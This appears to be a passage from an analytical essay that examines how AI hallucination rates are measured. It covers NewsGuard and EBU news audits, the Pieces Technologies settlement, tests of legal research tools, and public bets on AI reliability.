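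He argued that developers had a strong financial incentive to fix the problem, because they license models to companies and governments that insist on trustworthy information. As an example of what was possible, he cited Microsoft's Copilot, which had a licence to use NewsGuard's ratings of news sources and its catalogue of false claims. His forecast therefore also promoted his own company's product.

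"Begin to stop" doesn't commit him to any rate, and neither does his other wording, in *Predictions for journalism 2024*, that models would make "good progress". The obvious way to grade him is to compare NewsGuard's later audits with its 2023 test, in which the rate was at least 80 percent.

### How NewsGuard tests a chatbot

For each audit, NewsGuard's analysts take ten provably false claims that are spreading online and write three prompts about each. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, an "innocent user" asks about the claim neutrally, a "leading prompt" assumes it is true and asks for more details, and a "malign actor" tries to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The Decoder describes one of the false claims from August 2025, that the leader of Moldova's parliament had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". It came from a Russian influence operation. An innocent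 user would ask whether he had said it, a leading prompt might ask why he said it, and a malign actor might ask for a post attacking him over it.

A chatbot can debunk the claim, repeat it, or decline to respond. NewsGuard counts an answer that repeats the claim as misinformation even if it adds a caveat urging caution. The resulting rate is per response, but it covers only the claim under test. An answer that debunks the quotation but gets the date of the Moldovan election wrong would presumably pass.

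Each chatbot gets 30 prompts, so one answer changes its rate of false answers by 3.3 percentage points. In August 2025 Anthropic's Claude had the lowest rate, 10 percent, or three answers, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 27 percent. Google's Gemini gave five false answers, but a difference of two is too small to show that it was really worse. Pi, from Suleyman's former company Inflection, had the highest rate, 57 percent.

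The malign prompts fit poorly with the usual meaning of hallucination, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request produces false text but doesn't mislead the person who asked for it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people come to chatbots with assumptions or agendas. Some surely do, but they don't necessarily send two thirds of all prompts about false claims.

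A chatbot's measured error rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts in the audit. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports on a NewsGuard audit of Le Chat, a chatbot made by the French company Mistral. Its error rate was about 10 percent on neutral prompts, 60 percent on leading ones and 80 percent on malicious ones. Weighting the three styles equally gives the 50 percent that NewsGuard reported for English. If 90 percent of prompts were neutral, 9 percent leading and 1 percent malicious, the rate would be 9 + 5.4 + 0.8, or about 15 percent, and Le Chat would fall below a 20 percent threshold without any change to the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a similar weakness, "acute fragility under imperfect prompts", in six commercial chatbots that answered questions about emerging news.

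### Did the error rate double?

In September 2025 NewsGuard (2025) announced that the leading chatbots had repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August, up from 18 percent a year earlier. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the same year. The table also includes the first edition of the audit, with figures from MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*, and the July 2025 edition, with figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

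| Edition | Repeated the claim | Didn't answer | Debunked the claim | Repeated it, of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Among answered prompts, the share of false answers rose from 18/69, or 26 percent, in August 2024 to 35 percent a year later. That is an increase of about a third, not a doubling. Meanwhile the chatbots debunked more of the claims, 65 percent instead of 51. NewsGuard also publishes a broader fail rate that counts a non-answer as a failure, and this fell from 49 percent to 35. (For a malign prompt this is an odd rule, since a refusal to write propaganda is arguably the right reply.)

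The whole increase could have come from prompts that chatbots used to decline. If they treated the other 69 in every 100 exactly as before, the 31 newly answered prompts would have produced 17 false answers and 14 debunkings, an error rate of 55 percent. That is plausible if the chatbots had been declining mostly the recent and contentious topics on which they were least reliable. Nobody can check this directly because NewsGuard used different claims in the two years.

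Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers making chatbots decline to answer less often and giving them web access. Both steps improved some answers and made others worse. A search can turn up the falsehood itself, as it did with Google's microscopic bees, and this is more likely when a story is new and few reliable outlets have covered it. Crovitz's article cites a Pakistani website that in 2023 published a detailed report on the suicide of Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist, who never existed. The site had apparently used AI to rewrite a satirical piece from 2010.

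Web access doesn't explain every result, however. Perplexity was already an AI search engine in 2024, when it repeated none of the false claims, but a year later it repeated 46 percent of them, according to Euronews (2025). NewsGuard noted complaints from users but gave no other reason for the increase.

The choice of claims probably explains much of the variation in NewsGuard's results. Its broader fail rate was 24 percent in May 2025, 40 percent in June, 25 percent in July and 35 percent in August. The *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) traces the claims used in May to a single Russian network. Chatbots are unlikely to have become much better in July and much worse again in August. A comparison of the first edition with July 2025 would have shown false answers falling by a third, from 30 percent to 20 percent.

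Ten claims are too few to average out such differences. Suppose the share of chatbots that repeat a claim varies from one claim to another with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average over ten claims then has a standard error of about 8 points, and the difference between two editions has a standard error of about 11. A change of 17 points or more in either direction would occur about one time in eight even if the chatbots stayed the same. Testing more chatbots on the same ten claims wouldn't reduce this error.

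Crovitz's forecast came true in 2024, but only because it required so little improvement. Part of the fall from at least 80 percent to 18 percent reflects a change in the test, since the 2023 version was an attempt to provoke falsehoods, whereas only a third of the later prompts are malign. Some of the remaining improvement came from chatbots that declined to answer. The evidence for his argument about incentives is weaker. Copilot, which he cited as an example of good practice, was close to the 35 percent average in August 2025, though it is unclear whether Microsoft was still using NewsGuard's data by then.

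### The audits of 2026

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots tested in January 2026 repeated false claims "more than 28%" of the time. This rate is lower than in August 2025, but the difference is smaller than the change between July and August 2025. NewsGuard ran the test again in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate. The summary lists ChatGPT-5.2 among the systems tested, although OpenAI had made newer models the default by then, so either NewsGuard tested an old model or the label is out of date.

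The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard ran a more informative test in mid-July, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked the six chatbots most commonly used in the United States a neutral and a leading question about each story, for a total of 180 answers, and used no malign prompts. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

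NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the false premise or replied correctly at the start, analysed the story accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. It called answers that did only some of this "muddled" and counted them as failures. For example, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it, and mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. With muddled answers included, the failure rate was about 25 percent, above Suleyman's reported threshold. If at least a fifth of the failures were only muddled, the rate of complete failure was 20 percent or lower.

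NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines, which people would otherwise have used. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. This test is lenient, because one sound link is enough to pass even though the user might click on a different one. Even so, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links, and most of those on Microsoft's Bing did not debunk the story.

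A Google spokesperson told NPR that such queries are "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Google also said that some of the answers had already changed, and the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produced a summary. Reusing those questions to measure progress would therefore overstate it.

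### Two numbers from one study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined AI answers to questions about news and current affairs. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, and giving enough context.

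Graders rated each answer separately on each criterion, as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) explains this scale and describes a Polish repeat of the study. The Polish study put 60 questions to each of three assistants. The table shows the share of answers with a serious problem in both studies and among the answers that the German broadcaster DW graded for the EBU. The DW figures come from DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

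| Answers graded | Any criterion | Sourcing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, all answers | 45% | 31% | 20% |
| DW's answers only | 53% | not given | 29% |
| Polish repeat | 46% | 27% | 19% |

Forty-five percent of answers had a serious problem on at least one criterion, but only 20 percent had one with accuracy, so more than half of the seriously flawed answers had no serious accuracy problem. An entirely true answer could still count as seriously flawed because it named no source or left out necessary context. If minor problems count as well, the share of flawed answers rises to 81 percent, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

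The accuracy figure is the closest to a hallucination rate. It rightly includes outdated information as well as invented details, because a statement that used to be true is false when a model presents it as current. For example, one answer DW graded named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

Some of the sourcing problems are also hallucinations. Attributing a statement to the BBC that it never made is a false claim about the world, but omitting a link is not. The EBU's sourcing category combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so under the broad definition the hallucination rate is between 20 and 45 percent. Missing citations can far outnumber fabrications. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis on Google's AI summaries, in which the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine. Only a small fraction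 of those claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations.

The EBU's accuracy figure of 20 percent equals Suleyman's reported threshold. With 3,000 answers, the margin of error is at least 1.4 percentage points either way, so the study can't show whether the assistants met the threshold. The graders also had to decide which errors were serious, and they worked for organisations that compete with these products for audiences and, through the EBU, were pressing regulators to act. Their verdicts shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but a slightly more lenient group could easily have produced a figure of 17 percent.

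Gemini did worst in the EBU study, with serious problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. In the Polish repeat it again had the highest overall rate, 57 percent, but ChatGPT had serious accuracy problems more often, in 32 percent of answers compared with Gemini's 17 percent. A forecaster who used the overall rate in the Polish study to judge which assistant hallucinated most would have wrongly picked Gemini instead of ChatGPT.

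The EBU reported some improvement since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent to 37 percent. The 37 percent figure apparently covers only the BBC's part of the new study, which makes it the right comparison because the first study used BBC content. Comparing 51 percent with the new study's overall figure of 45 percent would understate the improvement.

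The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published a repeat. It was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Reuters asked the four companies for comment on the original study, but no detailed reply from any of them appears to be public.

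### What the questions were meant to find

NewsGuard's test estimates how often a chatbot repeats a false claim that a user puts to it, while the EBU's test estimates the quality of answers to more ordinary news questions. A chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other. Perplexity repeated almost half of NewsGuard's false claims in August 2025, but only 8 percent of its answers in the Polish study had serious accuracy problems. Gemini did much better than Perplexity on NewsGuard's test and worse in the Polish study.

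Even among ordinary questions, results vary by subject. In the Polish study, 33 percent of answers on topics from national newspapers had at least one serious problem of any kind, compared with 60 percent for specialist magazines and 67 percent for luxury women's magazines. These groups are small, averaging 15 questions per assistant, but the results suggest that asking only about major national stories makes assistants look more reliable than they are. Results also vary by language. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that chatbots in NewsGuard's seven-language audit failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, with non-answers counted as failures.

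The wording of a request can also affect which faults a user sees. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month to list the five most important news events in Québec and give the exact web address of an article about each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of the 839 addresses led to an article. Someone who asked for the same news without links would not have seen most of these failures.

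None of these audits estimates an error rate over everything people ask. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests are about the news, and that two of those 50 involve a false claim that is circulating. If the chatbot fails on 35 percent of those two, 20 percent of the other 48 and 5 percent of the remaining 950, it gives about 58 bad answers, an overall rate of 5.8 percent. Doubling the failure rate on false claims would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Google's objection that such queries are rare is therefore a good one if the question is average reliability. But a person who used the chatbot only for news would get a bad answer about 21 percent of the time, and news was the first field Marcus named when he called such a rate unacceptable.

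## Products sold on a stated error rate: Pieces Technologies and legal research tools

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, works in medical information, another of the fields Marcus named. It sells hospitals a tool that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Both figures equal 0.001 percent, which is 20,000 times lower than 20 percent, although the names suggest different grades of error.

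In September 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), states that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time. The office found that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals. The release gives no rate of its own and doesn't explain what the investigators counted.

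Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that this rate was the "sole focus" of the agreement. *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company's complaint that the press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. Because the two sides settled, no court decided whether the stated rate was accurate.

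The agreement runs for five years, though Pieces can ask the state to end it after one. It includes no civil penalty, as the National Law Review points out, even though Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. If Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI products, it has to disclose what the metric means and how Pieces calculated it. It must also make sure that hospital staff understand how far they can rely on the summaries. The agreement sets no maximum error rate, so Pieces may sell a product with any rate it describes accurately.

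### What the word "severe" does

A company that advertises a severe hallucination rate first has to decide which errors are severe, and this decision can affect the rate more than the quality of the software does. The table shows a hypothetical check of 100,000 summaries.

| Errors that count | Summaries with such an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any statement the patient's record doesn't support | 4,000 | 4% |
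| Errors a doctor would bother to correct | 500 | 0.5% |
| Errors that could change the treatment | 50 | 0.05% |
| Errors that seriously harmed a patient | 1 | 0.001% |

All four rates are accurate, and the highest is 4,000 times the lowest. Only the last would look impressive in an advertisement, but a hospital needs one of the first three to judge how carefully its doctors must read the summaries.

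The last row also depends on the hospital. Suppose a summary gives ten times the correct dose of a drug and a nurse notices before anyone administers it. The error is severe if the definition includes potential harm, but not if it includes only actual harm. If only actual harm counts, a hospital with watchful nurses will have a lower severe hallucination rate than a careless one that uses the same software.

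The press release quotes the advertised rate as less than "1 per 100,000" without a unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces has generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the unit is a summary, the advertised rate allows up to 54 severe hallucinations in that many summaries. If the unit is a factual claim and each summary makes 20, it allows 1,080, or one for every 5,000 summaries. A hospital that knew the definition and the method of calculation could tell which of these applied, which is the best argument for the disclosure that Texas required.

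### How many checks a small rate needs

If severe errors occur independently at a true rate *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest rate compatible with finding none, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates this upper limit is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 checks with no severe errors, or about 474,000 with one.

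| Rate to rule out | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

If a doctor takes five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. No hospital will do that before buying software. A hospital that checked 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could conclude only that the rate was probably below 0.3 percent, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

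A product with a true error rate of one in 200,000, half the advertised rate, would still have a 78 percent chance of making at least one error in 300,000 checks. A false claim takes far fewer checks to expose. If a product's true rate is one in 100,000, a severe error will turn up in the first 1,000 summaries only about 1 percent of the time, so a hospital that finds one that early has good reason to doubt the claim.

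These numbers are valid only if the checks are independent, which is an optimistic assumption for hospital records. The software may summarise the same patient's record every day and repeat a mistake each time. If 300,000 summaries cover 30,000 patients, at ten each, they could provide as little evidence as 30,000 independent checks, enough to show only that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Pieces had generated more than enough summaries for a test of this size, but somebody would have had to check them. Dividing the number of errors that hospital staff report by the number of summaries would understate the error rate if staff left some errors unreported. Fifty reports about 5.4 million summaries would be just under one per 100,000, but if staff reported only one severe error in 20, the real number would be 1,000, or about 19 per 100,000. An automatic grader could read every summary, but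 if it wrongly flagged one sound summary in 10,000, its false alarms alone would be ten times the advertised rate.

Testing a threshold of 20 percent takes far less work. The margin of error near that rate is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/*n*), so about 1,500 answers give a margin of plus or minus 2 percentage points. If a model's measured rate is 17 percent on 1,500 answers, a resolver can be fairly confident that its rate on those kinds of questions is below Suleyman's reported threshold. A measured rate of 19 percent would be too close to the threshold to tell. Halving the margin would take four times as many answers.

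### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell AI tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a legal database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the lawyer's question. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 preprint by Magesh, Surani and colleagues, quotes the companies' advertising. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in Westlaw, the company's research service.

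Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in the spring of 2024 and published their study, *Hallucination-Free?*, in a journal in 2025. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running them (with one exception), so they could not keep only the questions that made the tools fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 asked about law that varies by place or date, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise.

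Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement. They count an answer as incomplete if the tool declines to reply or gives correct information without citing anything. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently regraded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original verdict on 85 percent of them.

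The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination | Hallucination, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general model of the time, which had no database to search and hallucinated in 43 percent of its answers. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it didn't fully answer most questions. When it did give a complete answer, it was about as unreliable as Westlaw's tool.

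Lexis+ AI meets a 20 percent threshold if every question is counted, but narrowly misses it if incomplete answers are excluded. The 95 percent confidence interval for its 17 percent hallucination rate runs from about 12 to 22 percent, so the sample of 202 questions is too small to show whether the true rate was below 20. Westlaw's interval starts at about 27 percent. Part of Westlaw's higher rate probably comes from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If errors were spread evenly through the text, Westlaw's rate would be about 22 percent for answers of 219 words.

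### Whether a working link is enough

One of Lexis+ AI's answers described a Missouri law that made it an offence to camp on state land without permission, and cited the Missouri Supreme Court decision that struck the law down. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that the link led to a real case, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would have wrongly told a client that the law was still in force.

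After the tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and said that "our promise is not perfection", only that the linked citations are free of hallucinations. This is a reasonable defence if customers read the advertisement as narrowly as the company did. Magesh and colleagues reply that, by this definition, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would also be free of hallucinations. They also mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 before that year had begun. If the report is accurate, the tool failed even the narrow test.

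One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another defined it as answers that "sound plausible but are completely false". The company refused the researchers access to Westlaw's AI tool three times and granted it only after they had published their first results, so they tested it a month later than the other tools.

The companies could also object that the questions were unusually hard. Magesh and colleagues agree that their rates don't estimate how often the tools mislead lawyers in everyday use, since they designed the questions to be challenging and only the companies know what lawyers ask. This is a serious limit on the 17 and 33 percent figures. But the advertising promised zero hallucinations, which a single one on a fair legal question disproves, and the researchers found dozens.

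Searching a good database evidently doesn't prevent all errors. In nearly half of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, the search had not found the right documents. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant documents but misstated their contents, for instance by presenting a defendant's statement as the court's ruling. Another answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

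### Newer tests

The companies have changed their products since 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the study with caution because it seems to describe older versions. The most detailed newer test is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. In July 2025, Vals AI put about 200 questions from large US law firms to ChatGPT and three specialised tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialised tools scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80 percent.

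LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) concludes from these scores that roughly one answer in five contains an error, which would put all four products at Suleyman's reported threshold. That inference is doubtful because Vals AI averaged the graders' marks and allowed partial credit. A score of 80 percent could mean that one answer in five was worthless or that every answer had a small flaw. A low mark can also mean that the product failed to find the relevant law and admitted it, which is an abstention, not a hallucination.

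LLRX also writes that the products beat a human score of 69 percent. That number is the lawyers' overall score, which combines accuracy with the quality of their citations and presentation. The products' overall scores ranged from 74 to 78 percent, so their lead was smaller than LLRX's comparison suggests.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing from the report. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part and then kept its results private. A company is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores probably overstate how well the industry's tools perform. They also don't show whether the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have improved.

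The best evidence on more recent models is the HalluHard test described earlier, in which two leading models with web search still hallucinated on about a third of the legal questions. That is close to Westlaw's rate in 2024, but HalluHard's questions were different and deliberately difficult, so the similar rates don't mean that nothing has improved.

LLRX describes a randomised trial from late 2024 in which 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool with a legal database, made about as many hallucinated claims as students who used no AI. Those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no database, wrote better analyses but introduced hallucinations. The error rate in finished work is probably the most useful one for a law firm, because it accounts for the model errors that people catch and the errors they would have made anyway. It can't settle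 a forecast about the models, since a careful user can correct an unreliable model's mistakes.

### A count of cases is not a rate

Marcus cited Damien Charlotin's database of court cases when it had 914 entries. *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) reports that a public database of such cases had passed 2,000 court decisions by late October 2026. A running total grows even if courts find fewer cases each month, so the increase doesn't confirm that hallucinations are getting worse.

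The number of new cases is more informative, but recent reports of it seem to conflict. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) calls the problem "accelerating", because Charlotin recorded 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research that found a worldwide fall in the second and third quarters of 2026. Both reports can be true if cases peaked early in the year. Legal Reader also repeats a projection of 1,200 to 1,300 US cases for 2026, which would require more cases in the second half than in the first. That now looks unlikely, although people may still add cases from recent months. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes that the database relies on public contributions and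 isn't a definitive list.

Even an accurate count of new cases has the same weakness as the total Marcus cited, because it also depends on how much people use the models and how carefully they check. Suppose people file a million documents written with AI in a quarter. The model invents something in 10 percent of them, the person filing misses it in 2 percent of those, and a judge or opponent catches and records it in 20 percent of the documents where it was missed. The database grows by 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 400 cases. If lawyers check more carefully and miss only 1 percent, it grows by only 200, although the model is no better.

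The same problem affects comparisons between products. Charlotin told AFP that most of the offending documents came from mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT, and the report cites the data as a sign that specialised legal tools are more reliable. They may well be more reliable, but ChatGPT would also dominate the database if it were simply the most widely used tool. Legal Reader cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60 percent of the US cases involved people representing themselves, few of whom are likely to pay for a professional legal database.

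The count also depends on whether the unit is a case or an error. In May 2026 a federal judge in Louisiana found seven false or distorted quotations in one brief that a lawyer had written with Claude, which is one case but seven errors. LawDistrict counted 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were citations of cases that don't exist, 26 percent misrepresented real cases and 20 percent were false quotations. A promise that every link leads to a real case would cover the first kind but not necessarily the other two, which make up almost half the errors.

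A court could estimate how often the filings it receives contain invented cases by drawing 1,500 at random and checking every citation. If 1 percent contained an invented case, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. Measuring how often the models invent citations would require the drafts from before the lawyers checked them.

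## Writing a reliability forecast that can be settled

Marcus's offer to Suleyman apparently did not lead to a bet, but in December 2024 Marcus made one with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

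At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. Marcus only has to believe the chance is lower. Readers can therefore infer a lot about Brundage's confidence from the odds but almost nothing about Marcus's, and the two men added a note warning them about this.

Three of the tasks explicitly rule out invented material.

| Task | Wording | What the system may invent |
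|---|---|---|
| Follow and summarise a new film | without "making up anything that didn't actually happen" | Nothing |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | "without obvious hallucinations that aren't grounded in reliable sources" | Nothing obvious |
| Write legal briefs | "without hallucinating any cases" | No cases |

The ban for legal briefs is absolute but narrow. A brief that misquotes a real case would satisfy it, but the task also requires the brief to be "cogent", so the judges might still reject it. The ban for biographies is looser because it covers only "obvious" hallucinations, and a plausible wrong date might pass.

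Marcus and Brundage don't specify how many briefs a system has to write. If it invents a case in one brief out of 100, it has a 90 percent chance of writing ten briefs without inventing a case, but only a 37 percent chance of writing 100. They are more precise about mathematics, where a system has to translate published proofs into a form that software can check. A footnote requires it to succeed on all 20 papers in the test. A system that handles 95 percent of such papers correctly would pass only 36 percent of the time.

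Brundage can still win if AI fails two tasks, so failing all three in the table would lose him the bet. He also needs AI to complete at least one of three other tasks, which call for Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries. If he loses, the result alone won't show whether hallucinations were the reason.

A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome with "broad discretion". The judges are to consider whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. They can therefore count a task as feasible even if nobody has tried it because it would not be profitable. This is fair to Brundage but hard to apply to a ban on hallucinations, because nobody can count the invented cases in briefs that no system has written.

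The bet has a year left to run. Marcus, who is a party to it, wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* in December 2025 that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks. The gap between four and none suggests how much the wording leaves open to interpretation. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. Both assessments are now old. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with proofs or counterexamples verified by software. Translating any published proof is a different task, but AI looks much closer to doing it than when the two men made the bet.

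### A bet won and an argument left over

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet $100 against Vitor, a commenter on his blog Astral Codex Ten, about image generators. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it often attached a property to the wrong object. When a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might wear the lipstick. Vitor thought fixing this would take a real understanding of the scene. Alexander wrote in *My Bet* that he expected a bigger model of the same kind to fix it, because Gary Marcus's earlier examples of AI failures had mostly disappeared within a year or two.

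Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reproduces the bet's criteria. On 1 June 2025 the two men would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one or more images were "correct in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

The bet required an image to be right in "every particular," but only one image in ten had to meet that standard, which is a low bar. A model with a 6.7 percent chance of getting each image right has a 50 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and so an even chance of passing at least three of the five prompts and winning the bet for Alexander. Such a rule is reasonable for a bet about whether a model can do something at all, but under a similar rule for hallucinations, a chatbot would pass with one true answer in ten.

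In September 2022, three months into a three-year bet, Alexander announced that he had won. He thought Google's Imagen had got three prompts right. Readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the same images. Alexander withdrew his claim after they accepted the images for only one prompt. They judged that the bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and that a basketball was more orange than red.

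Chen's team graded newer models in January 2024 and accepted images for two of the five prompts. Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62 percent, and some were furious. In December 2024 Alexander thought a later version of Imagen had satisfied three, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he waited for the deadline. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's GPT-4o model made images that satisfied all five prompts. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander announced the result on 8 July.

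Vitor conceded but complained about how Alexander had behaved. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that, without consulting Vitor, he had slightly changed the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory, and then retracted the claim. He apologised. The change was probably to let robots stand in for people, because some early models refused to draw people. The bet had five fixed prompts and a named judge, but it evidently also needed a rule about who could change its terms.

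Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the result proved Alexander's point. Their underlying dispute was about compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He also pointed out that the bet's five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. He had already acknowledged in his victory post that it failed on a much harder one.

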